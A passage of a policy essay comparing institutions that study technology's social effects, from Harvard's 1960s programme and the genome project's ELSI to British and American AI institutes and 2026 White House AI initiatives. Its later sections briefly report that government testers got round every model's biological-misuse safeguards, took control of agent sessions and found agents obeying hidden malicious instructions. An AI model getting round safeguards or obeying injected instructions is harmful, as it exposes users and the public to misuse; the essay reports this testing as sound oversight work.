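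Automation was a public worry at the time. Hopper published an essay in 1964 warning that computers would cause mass unemployment and could lead to revolution in the United States. The Harvard group took on the effects of technology on nearly everything, including values, politics, education, cities and medicine, when it could have asked the narrower question of which workers were losing their jobs to machines and what would help them.

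Some of the Harvard program's work was good. In *Run, Computer, Run* (1969), the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger argued that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated what computers could soon do for schools. Richard Rosenbloom and Robin Marris edited a book on new kinds of enterprise for developing poor city districts, and Everett Mendelsohn and colleagues edited one on biomedical innovation. The program also published annual reports and surveys of the research literature. Its final review (Harvard University, 1972) runs to 285 pages.

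A school board could have used Oettinger's book and a city government could have used Rosenbloom and Marris's, but the two books had little to do with each other. Mesthene tried to connect such work with a general theory. He held that technology creates new possibilities, that societies have to change their institutions to take advantage of them, and that many problems arise because individuals and companies make decisions without considering the harm to everyone else. He therefore wanted stronger public decision-making. This is sensible, but a legislator could not use it to work out which decisions to move from companies to the government, or who should make them.

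The group's 1969 report was more cheerful. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'*, it found that technology had given most Americans more personal choice, wider experience and a stronger sense of their own worth than ever before. The student newspaper summed this up as "Science is good for you." The finding is hard to test because it depends on which choices one counts. A factory worker may be able to buy more than his father could but have less say over how he does his job.

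### McDermott's criticism

John McDermott attacked Mesthene's theory in "Technology: The Opiate of the Intellectuals", an essay published in the *New York Review of Books* in July 1969. He accused Mesthene of an ideology he named "laissez innover", after laissez-faire economics. Its believers assume that innovation tends to serve the general welfare in the long run, so society needs only to adjust to it and correct the side effects.

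McDermott argued that large technical systems concentrate power, because they need managers who understand the whole system, while everyone else has to carry out instructions without the information to judge them. He gave the example of the American military in Vietnam, where an operation could seem rational to its planners and senseless to the soldiers who took part. On this view, technology gives managers more choices and the people they manage fewer, and a statement about what it does for "most Americans" hides the difference. He also thought the theory suited the experts who held it, because they would gain authority if governments followed their advice.

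McDermott's label was somewhat unfair to Mesthene, who rejected the idea that technology is purely a blessing as firmly as the idea that it is purely a curse, and who acknowledged that reliance on experts makes it harder for citizens to take part in decisions. But Mesthene treated the power of experts as one more problem for better institutions to solve, and he did not design any. McDermott was more specific about who gains and who loses, but he relied on examples rather than systematic evidence and proposed no institutions either.

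IBM's money may partly explain the optimism, and critics now make the same argument about AI research that AI companies pay for. Oettinger's book is evidence that IBM did not simply buy favourable conclusions, because the company had bought an educational publisher in 1964 and had an interest in selling computers to schools. But a sponsor can also influence research by choosing its subject and scholars, without asking for a particular conclusion. IBM chose a very broad subject, which allowed the group to avoid questions such as whether a single company should dominate the computer industry. The Justice Department sued IBM over that question in January 1969.

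### Why the Harvard Program achieved so little

The programme lasted until about 1972, according to SNAC's archive record *Records of the Program on Technology and Society, 1963-1972 (inclusive)*, so it ended roughly two years early. A programme may close because it has spent its money or its director wants to leave, so the early end alone does not prove that IBM lost patience or that the work was poor. The reason it closed matters less here than why it had so little effect on what institutions did.

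Several of the Harvard Program's individual studies were useful, but they did not add up to an answer because nobody had asked a question that they could answer together. "How does technology change society?" has no point at which a researcher can stop and hand over a result. Poor research is not a convincing explanation, given the useful studies. Impatience is a weak one too, because eight years was longer than the Air Force waited for RAND's study of bomber bases and about twice as long as Camelot's planners had asked for.

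The lack of a client made this worse. The Harvard Crimson's *Advisors to Aid Technology Research* reports that the university formed an advisory committee of 29 men to help evaluate and communicate the results. Such a committee can find readers, but it has no decision of its own to make. A client with a decision to make would have forced Mesthene to choose among his subjects. A legislator voting on retraining for displaced workers, for example, would have had little use for a theory of values.

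A smaller effort on almost the same subject had more effect. In the late 1960s a committee of the House of Representatives asked the National Academy of Sciences how the government could assess the consequences of new technologies before they spread. In 1969 the Academy's panel, led by Harvard's dean of engineering, Harvey Brooks, recommended creating new bodies to do this, including one to serve Congress. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it until 1995. Congress might have set up such an office without the panel, because Emilio Daddario, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, had introduced a bill for something similar in 1967. Daddario already wanted an institution and needed help designing it, whereas nobody had wanted such help from Mesthene.

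## The ethics and policy budget of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, spent part of its American budget on a programme to study the project's social consequences. The programme, called ELSI (short for ethical, legal and social implications), still exists. Its subject was nearly as broad as the Harvard Program's, but it received a fixed share of a growing government budget and never had to look for another donor. It also had an advisory group that was supposed to turn research into policy, which lasted about eight years.

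### Watson's promise

James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, took charge of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1988. That October, answering a reporter's question at a press conference, he promised 3 to 5 per cent of the budget for work on ethical and social issues. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996) reports that two official studies had already described the likely problems, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on them. Eric Juengst, who ran NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, recalls that Congress was as surprised as the scientists. One senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise the "vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'".

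The Department of Energy (DOE), NIH's partner in the project, needed more persuasion. At a hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told a DOE official that setting money aside would show whether the department was serious. The department then committed 3 per cent. NIH also started at 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum for NIH (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*).

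By the end of the 1999 budget year, NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and DOE had spent $18.2 million. DOE later closed its programme, but NIH's genome institute spent $23 million in 2021 alone, almost twice the annual budget of Wallsten's proposed institute. The money grew with the budget for genome research, so ELSI's supporters did not have to show results to win the increase. ELSI's funding was still small compared with funding for the science. Juengst notes that by 1993 the programme had paid out a little over $10 million in total, about as much as a single genome researcher received in one year.

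### How NIH chose the grants

Most of the money went to university researchers who proposed their own projects. NIH's 1990 announcement invited applications on nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, reproductive decisions and the definition of disease. Outside reviewers from fields such as law, theology, genetic counselling and genetics judged each application, and the genome centre's advisory council then reviewed it.

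Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant who wrote a detailed critique for the Institute of Medicine, points out that NIH used different reviewers for each application, so they could judge whether a project was good but not whether the projects together left out something important. The programme left out much about patents because its advisers believed that other NIH staff were handling commercial questions. A dispute over patenting pieces of DNA then set Watson against NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, and contributed to his resignation in 1992.

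Hanna also thought the process gave academics too much control over the agenda, since only people who could write a grant application had a say. The first grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men in academic and policy posts, for projects such as "Legal and Ethical Issues Raised by the Genome Project" and "Ethical and Legal Implications of Genetic Testing". The grantees mostly wrote books and articles for other academics, and nobody at NIH had the job of combining the findings into something a legislator could use.

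The funding rules may also have influenced the choice of research. In 2000 an official review found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the grants, and suggested that NIH's standard research grant might be responsible. This is plausible, because a philosopher who wants to write a book has no experiment to describe in an application. Juengst says that NIH scientists found proposals for books quaint.

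### The working group

NIH and DOE also had a joint working group on ELSI, which was supposed to advise on policy. It held its first formal meeting in September 1989 under Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist and president of the Hereditary Disease Foundation. Wexler also sat on the genome project's advisory committee, but the working group's other six members were technically temporary consultants whom the genome centre's director could dismiss at will. At first the group had no research staff of its own.

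Nobody had decided how ELSI's advice would reach people who could act on it. At a congressional hearing in 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked Healy what would happen if ELSI produced a valuable legislative proposal. She replied that anyone could read the reports. When he pressed her, she described a route through the health department and the White House, but said that as far as she knew, no proposal had yet taken it. In 1992 a House committee concluded that ELSI could not present recommendations effectively and called for a federally chartered advisory commission to make policy (Human Genome News, *House Report Recommends Policy Commission for U.S. Human Genome Project*, 1992).

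Research grants were also slow. By 1990 doctors could test healthy people for the most common mutation behind cystic fibrosis, a serious lung disease that a child can inherit if both parents carry the gene. That September the working group asked for trials before anyone offered the test to the whole population. Eight institutions began the trials in 1992, but Hanna reports that by early 1993 the test was cheaper and more accurate and much of the debate had died down. The trials set a useful precedent, because other parts of NIH began to study the psychological effects of new genetic tests as well as their accuracy.

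The programme worked faster when NIH could act on the advice itself. Scientists who look for disease genes often study large families, and federal rules did not address whether they could recruit people through their relatives or alter a family tree before publishing it. Scientists and patients raised these questions at an ELSI conference in February 1991. By the end of 1993, NIH's office for protecting research subjects had added a chapter on family studies to its guidebook for the boards that approve research on people. Every such board in the country received the guidebook, and an alliance of patients' groups turned its points into questions for families to ask researchers.

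### Why the working group ended

Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, wanted the working group to concentrate on policy. He gave it two professional staff and added clinicians, genome scientists and members of the public, but these changes did not make it more independent. In early 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for a collection of essays on behavioural genetics, and its new chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned. She accused his centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions, and said he had begun to "stack" the membership. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

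In April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at DOE, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. The committee reported in December that the working group's responsibilities were too broad for any single body. It thought a centre for mapping genes was the wrong place to make policy on health insurance or employment. The committee also heard serious complaints that the working group lacked resources and independence, and that NIH staff had not shared essential information with the group.

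The committee wanted to leave the research grants where they were, overseen by a small group, and to coordinate ethics work better across NIH. It wanted to move policy work to a new advisory committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of this change, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins used the evaluation to get rid of a troublesome group. The committee's reasoning was sound whatever his motives, since the head of a genome laboratory has no authority over insurance companies. The Secretary created an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, but Dolan and colleagues think few of the bodies that took over this work were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

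### Genetic discrimination, from 1991 to 2008

If a healthy woman learned in the early 1990s that she had a mutation that made breast cancer much more likely, an insurer in most American states could refuse to sell her an individual health policy or charge her more for one. An employer that paid for its staff's medical care had a reason not to hire her. People who feared this might avoid a useful test or refuse to take part in genetic research.

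In January 1991 the ELSI working group created a task force on genetics and insurance, with members from the insurance industry, company benefit plans and patients' groups, along with scholars who studied the subject. In its May 1993 report, the task force argued that most illnesses involve both genes and environment, so it made little sense to protect genetic information while insurers could still use a cholesterol test. It recommended that everyone have basic health coverage, and that no information about a person's past, present or future health affect whether they got it or what they paid.

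At an awards dinner, Wexler explained the recommendations to Hillary Clinton, who led the White House task force on health care. The Clinton administration included them in its health reform bill, which Congress never passed.

In 1995 the working group and the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a partnership between government and private organisations, recommended a more limited reform, a ban that covered only genetic information. It would have barred insurers from using such information, or a person's request for genetic services, to refuse coverage or set premiums. That same year, members of Congress introduced the first bill for a Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act.

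The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, a broader law, solved part of the problem. Group health plans, which most Americans get through an employer, could no longer treat a genetic risk as an existing illness in someone who was still healthy. But insurers could still charge the employer more for the whole group, and the law's genetic provisions did not protect people who bought their own insurance, as *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* explains.

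On employment, the working group tried to use an existing law, the Americans with Disabilities Act. In April 1991 it asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act, to protect people with a genetic risk. The commission adopted none of the group's recommendations in its final regulations. After years of argument with ELSI researchers, Senate staff and the Justice Department, it agreed in 1995 that the Act covered genetic tests before hiring. This was only guidance, which a court could reject.

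The main bill took thirteen years to pass. The Senate passed versions of it without opposition in 2003 and 2005, but the House leadership did not bring them to a vote. In 2008, after control of the House changed, the House passed the bill by 414 votes to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 21 May. According to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*, the Act forbids health insurers to use genetic information in decisions about eligibility, coverage or premiums, and employers to use it in decisions about hiring, firing, pay or promotion. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. *Cancer Genetic Predisposition and Clinical Applications* notes that employers with fewer than 15 staff are also exempt.

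### How much of the Act ELSI can claim

The ELSI programme contributed to the text of the 2008 Act, although Dolan and colleagues overstate its role when they list the Act among the concrete policy results that ELSI research produced. The Act counts a person's request for genetic services as genetic information, so an insurer cannot penalise someone merely for asking about a test. The working group and its partner had recommended this unusual protection in 1995, which is the best evidence of the programme's influence. Congress might have thought of it independently, but is less likely to have done so than to have decided independently to ban discrimination.

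The basic idea did not depend on ELSI. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied genetic testing in the workplace in 1983, and Wisconsin had its own law on genetic tests and health insurance by 1992. Hanna found that the insurance industry and several other bodies were studying the problem at the same time as the ELSI task force. The bill was long delayed in Congress because employers and insurers opposed it and House leaders would not schedule a vote, not because research was lacking. Patients' groups, legislators and Collins campaigned for it for years. Without ELSI, the United States would probably still have passed a law of this kind, perhaps somewhat later and with less careful definitions.

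Congress also rejected the task force's main argument of 1993 by passing an Act that protects genetic information but not other medical information. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 came closer to the original recommendation. From 2014, it stopped health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health. That law came out of a much larger political fight, and it is hard to give ELSI much credit for it.

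Genome scientists stood to gain from the 2008 Act because they needed volunteers who were not afraid of being tested. Juengst concedes that a cynic could see the whole programme as enlightened self-interest, with the project helping to make society safer for its own research. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well a set-aside would work when a project's interests conflict with the public's.

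### Could ELSI researchers criticise the genome project?

Watson made remarks that his critics could use against him. Andrews reported that he once told a meeting, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had fallen out with Watson's successor, and the remark may have been a joke. But *Grand Challenges in Global Health* records that Watson also said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". He did, however, insist on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the genome project, to the working group.

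The programme avoided the most basic question, which was whether the Human Genome Project should go ahead at all. At a 1991 workshop, ELSI researchers ranked the policy issues that the project raised but left this one out. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grant holders, thought this was reasonable because nobody would trust a study of the project's value that the project had paid for.

Juengst answers that peer review protected researchers once they had a grant. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner first studied how the project affected small laboratories, and then how it set its priorities, including ELSI's. Dorothy Nelkin analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. One geneticist called ELSI the only federal science programme they had seen that "feeds the dogs that bite it". However, NIH cancelled a conference on genetics and crime after reviewers had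 approved the grant, though it later restored the money.

These examples are good evidence that ELSI money did not simply buy agreement, although Juengst ran the programme and had an interest in defending it. The examples can't show which proposals scholars never submitted because they expected NIH to refuse them. The working group had much less protection than the grant holders. Collins could veto its book, while a professor with a grant could publish one without asking him.

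ELSI also affected what bioethicists worked on. When asked whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, the geneticist Eric Lander replied that it was much more likely to distort research in bioethics. Dolan and colleagues cite a more recent version of this argument by Rachel Fabi and Daniel Goldberg, who say that funding the ethics of new technologies draws attention away from problems that matter more to people of colour. A scholar who might have studied why poor patients cannot see a doctor has a financial reason to study genetic tests instead.

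### A new academic field

Juengst thinks critics judged the programme by the wrong standard. In his view, ELSI could produce the knowledge and train the people that good policy would need, but it could not make policy itself. He called it an "un-commission", a scattered community of experts who would notice problems and take them to whichever office could deal with them. He also doubted that an official commission would do better. Congress created a bioethics board and an advisory committee in 1985, and disputes over abortion ended both before the committee had issued a report.

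ELSI built a research field. According to *Adapt or perish?*, Watson's decision made NIH the largest public funder of bioethics research in the world. Dolan and colleagues say that almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies existed beforehand, and that ELSI scholars have since written thousands of books and articles. In 2020 NIH spent about $4 million, or 18 per cent of the ELSI budget, on training. Other governments copied the arrangement. In 2001 the Netherlands reserved 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget for social and ethical research, and Norway has reserved 2 to 5 per cent in biotechnology and nanotechnology.

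The number of publications is weak evidence of the programme's value, because almost any programme that spends this much on academics for thirty years will create a field. Stronger evidence is that officials sometimes needed the knowledge later. In one case that nobody could have planned for when NIH awarded the grants, ELSI research informed a federal advisory report on gene patents, a subject the working group had neglected. That report became part of the evidence in the 2013 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent naturally occurring human genes.

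Dolan and colleagues agree with Juengst that NIH should not require every ELSI project to affect policy. But they want NIH to decide who is responsible for taking the findings to policymakers, and either to train researchers to do this or to assign it to someone else. NIH had been receiving similar advice since 1992.

### A set-aside compared with a separate institute

A set-aside provides steady money, which a freestanding institute such as Wallsten's would have to raise. It also brings researchers close to the scientists whose work they study, which is why the 1996 committee wanted ELSI grants to stay inside the genome project. An outside institute could have written equally good guidance on family studies, but it would have had more trouble finding out what scientists searching for genes were doing and getting NIH to change its guidebook.

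A separate institute can ask whether the project should exist, compare it with other uses of the money, and publish a book the project's director dislikes. It can also assign ten people to one question and set a deadline. ELSI could rarely do this, because its researchers chose their own subjects and worked at different universities. The 1996 committee's division, with research inside the project and policy advice outside it, was a sensible way to get some of the advantages of each.

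A fixed share also ties the money to the cost of the science, which may have little to do with the size of the social problem. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, thought it absurd to spend 95 per cent on mapping genes and 5 per cent on the consequences when doctors could diagnose many diseases they could not treat. He suggested an even split, but neither he nor Watson had a method for calculating the right figure.

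In *An ELSI for AI* (2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposes using the genome programme as a model for AI. According to Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025), she wants community engagement to be central to the AI version. This would address Hanna's complaint that only academics and professionals could influence the agenda, though communities would still need an official who had to respond to them. Funding would be harder to arrange. Congress could reserve 5 per cent of NIH's genome budget because the government was paying for the research, but private companies pay for most advanced AI development, so imposing a similar rule on them would amount to a tax.

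## Government task forces on AI in Britain and the United States

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It gave the group £100 million and direct access to the Prime Minister, and said it would follow the example of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The group could therefore take its advice to someone able to act on it, which the advisers to the Human Genome Project never could. It later became permanent, and ministers have renamed it three times.

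The United States created a similar institute in the same year with much less money. In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on the risks of AI and how the federal government should respond.

### What the Vaccine Taskforce could do

The Vaccine Taskforce began work in the spring of 2020 under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent most of her career investing in new drugs. She reported to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, and her main task was to get an effective vaccine for the population as soon as possible. Nobody knew which of roughly 190 candidates would work, so by the end of the year her team had agreements for 357 million doses of seven vaccines, which used four technologies.

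Suppose each vaccine had a one-in-three chance of working, independent of the others. A government that ordered one vaccine would have a 67 per cent chance of ending up with none that worked, and ordering seven would cut that to about 6 per cent. The true risk with seven was higher, because most of the vaccines targeted the same protein and could have failed together. This was a good reason to buy several technologies as well as several brands.

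Britain gave its first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020, six days before the United States and almost three weeks before most of the European Union. Its medicines regulator also moved fast, so Britain might have gained a similarly short lead with an ordinary purchasing team. The early contracts probably mattered more in the following months, when Britain had more doses per person than its neighbours.

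The taskforce could work this way because the government was both the client and the buyer. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported that the government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion buying, making and distributing vaccines. A panel of ministers could approve contracts quickly, and clinical trials would show whether a vaccine worked. The drug companies, the regulator and the health service already existed, so Bingham did not have to design an institution.

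Like Bingham, the AI taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, came from outside government and had access to the Prime Minister, by then Rishi Sunak, but he did not have her powers. He recruited well-known researchers quickly, partly by paying more than the civil service usually does. But his £100 million budget was less than 1 per cent of the vaccine budget, and there was no product he could buy that would make AI safe. Bingham could offer companies money for doses, whereas Hogarth had to ask companies to let his staff test their unreleased models, and in April 2024 Politico reported that several had still not done so. He also had no equivalent of a clinical trial, because researchers had not agreed on what evidence would show that a model was safe.

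### From foundation models to security

The taskforce's purpose changed within months. When ministers announced it, they mostly wanted Britain to have its own capability in foundation models and to use them in public services. By the time Hogarth took over in June 2023, the emphasis was on safety research. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November, at the international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute was to test advanced models, do basic research on safety and share information with other governments, but ministers said it would not be a regulator.

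In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Wallsten thinks these changes narrowed the institute's scope. He says that the British and American institutes, two central members of the international network of such bodies, "have already degraded", and cites both in arguing that new government bodies are too politically fragile for the long-term research he has in mind.

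The British institute's record gives this claim little support. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it several times the size of the institute Wallsten proposes. It had also survived a change of governing party in 2024. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models over two years. One of the most useful findings concerned safeguards against biological misuse. Testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This shows legislators that companies can improve their safeguards considerably when they try.

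The institute also continued to study harms that have little to do with security. Its researchers and their university colleagues ran experiments on political persuasion with almost 77,000 people, and found that methods that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The trends report included a survey in which a third of British respondents said they had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. In 2026 the institute continued to support the writing of the International AI Safety Report.

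Wallsten is right that ministers narrowed the institute's scope when they removed bias, which was a legitimate subject. If he also means that the institute does less or worse work than before, he is wrong. The institute remains fragile because the minister can rename or redirect it again, and because companies can stop cooperating, as it has no legal right to their models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

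### Testing models and designing institutions

One view is that the institute's concentration on testing is a drift from its mandate. Sunak's summit was about how governments should control frontier AI, but the institute that came out of it measures what the models can do, which is easier to study and less controversial. Names have changed to reflect this work. In December 2025 the international network also dropped the word "safety" from its name, and it now describes its field as measurement, evaluation and science.

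Another view is that testing was a sensible place to begin, because in 2023 governments had almost no independent information about advanced models, and any later regulator or treaty body will need reliable tests. Testing has also changed what companies do. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and that the American institute had found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent sessions. OpenAI said it had fixed the second problem within one business day. The companies' own security teams might have found these faults later, but the delay matters when a product is already on sale.

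The second view is more convincing as a judgement of the institute, because ministers openly chose testing at the start and never asked it to design a regulator. The weakness is that they didn't ask anyone else to design one either. If the institute finds that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, it can tell the company and the minister. But no law or procedure determines who may delay the model's release, how quickly, on what evidence, or how the company could appeal.

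The institute has spent a little on questions closer to these. Its programme on "systemic" safety offered grants of up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects on how society can withstand AI's effects, including deepfakes and failures in finance or health care. Even if every project had been about institutions, the £4 million total would be about 6 per cent of one year's budget. The institute put nearly four times as much into the first round of a fund for research on alignment, the technical problem of making models behave as their makers intend.

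The institute's most promising work on procedure concerns safety cases, which regulators already use for nuclear plants and oil rigs. In a safety case, the developer argues step by step that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting and gives evidence for each step. In 2024 researchers from the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it is not capable of a serious cyberattack. The developer lists the ways the model might cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails those tasks even with good tools and expert help. A regulator could adopt the template almost unchanged, but someone must first decide who reads the argument and what happens if they reject it.

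### The American institute

The American AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. Its budget was $10 million, which Wallsten calls chronic underfunding. The British institute had about eight times as much at 2025 exchange rates, for a country with a fifth of the population. OpenAI and Anthropic still agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test their models before release, and it tested several jointly with the British institute.

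In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and linked its earlier work to censorship. Wallsten overstates the change in describing it as a complete shift of mission from safety to deregulation, since the institute had never regulated anyone. Its work moved towards national security and competition with China. In autumn 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on them were about twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. The finding is useful, but CAISI is badly placed to persuade foreign governments that the comparison was fair, because it also has to help American companies beat foreign competitors.

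*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced wider testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hatheway is unimpressed because the agreements are voluntary, the tests mostly concern cyber and biological threats, and CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Industry sources had told *The New York Times* that the administration had sidelined CAISI. Hatheway would prefer a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and money, that would also test for things like privacy and the accuracy of information.

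Her proposal would broaden the testing, but it would still depend on voluntary access, because an independent laboratory also needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. The Institute for Progress wants a larger budget for CAISI, which would bring its funding to roughly the British level, but CAISI would still depend on voluntary access.

### Three plans in five months

During 2026 the Trump administration considered several ways to oversee advanced AI models. In May, according to Hatheway, it was considering whether to create a working group of officials and executives to plan reviews of new models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency and other security offices would have reviewed the models, but a bad review would not necessarily have stopped a release.

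In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Companies would submit a model up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the model in America. Within days the White House was reviewing a plan of this type, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

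Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom had been senior AI officials, thought the choice of a FINRA-style body was the easy part. They identified five questions that its designers had not answered:

- **Independence.** Companies would pay for their own examiner, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the crash of 2008.
- **National security.** Tests would produce secrets that no broker's examination ever has, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies.
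- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept standards from an American body that the industry funds, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent.** Examiners see only what companies choose to show them, and most people able to do the tests work for the companies.
- **Measurement.** Nobody has a settled method, and a certificate for today's model says little about next month's version.

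They suggested that money from neutral sources pay for writing the standards and that companies pay for shared test equipment. The same contract would cover a company's funding and the access it granted, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either one. Examiners would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model. The proposals also included a small coalition, with members such as a defence research institute, a civil-liberties organisation and measurement scientists, to draft a fuller design with the companies and the government. That coalition would have resembled a mission-style programme, with one task and the White House as a likely client, but the administration chose something much lighter.

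### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration officially uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Accord and the later task force are not only about machines more capable than people. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the Accord's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and describes it as a four-point plan. The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

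Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The signatories said it may make sense to write its steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The three promises resemble the rules for company accounts that Congress tightened in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Those rules also rely on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But accountants work to common standards, and Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors, because auditors who depended on their clients for fees had been too lenient. Under the Accord, which has neither common standards nor such a board, each company could write its own controls and pay the firm that checks them.

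Officials and the companies agreed on the first dates at a meeting on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
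- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for its controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates are real progress for a two-month-old voluntary agreement, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. It is odd, though, that the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit. The first board review could take place on the day the standards are due, so it will mostly be able to confirm that the paperwork exists. The companies could improve this a good deal by adopting one common set of standards and publishing the auditors' main findings.

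### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (CNN, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, are outside participants.

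*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. Politico obtained the charter, and the Croatian broadcaster N1 relayed Politico's account in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. Wiles can extend the group's life or move its functions to another agency.

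The subjects in the group's charter reportedly include financial services, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity, the water supply, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If its members took these eleven in turn, they would have about eleven days for each. The consultants who planned the atomic authority in 1946 had even less time, but they had only one institution to design. Clayton and his colleagues also each have a large organisation or department to run.

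Some of the research will come from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The Force asked it for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third area is the closest to institutional design. On accountability, the advisers could address who must answer for a model that attacks another company's computers, and before which court or agency, or they could only describe the problem.

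The President is a client in the sense that he can order federal agencies to adopt the group's recommendations, but it is less clear what he wants from it. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces his announcement, which lists ensuring that America continues to lead the world as the first task and protecting Americans' interests after it. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that not being first increases the risks, particularly from America's adversaries. The two aims may be compatible for much of the work, such as protecting water systems from AI-assisted attacks. They conflict when a safety measure would delay a release, and the President has said repeatedly that he would put American leadership first.

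Trump has also ruled out much of what the group might recommend. He has rejected calls for new regulation, as The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* notes, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that people at the AI laboratories have to accept responsibility. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and included in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Like the Inquiry under Wilson, the Force will probably have the most influence on questions that the President has left open.

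### Reporting incidents to the government

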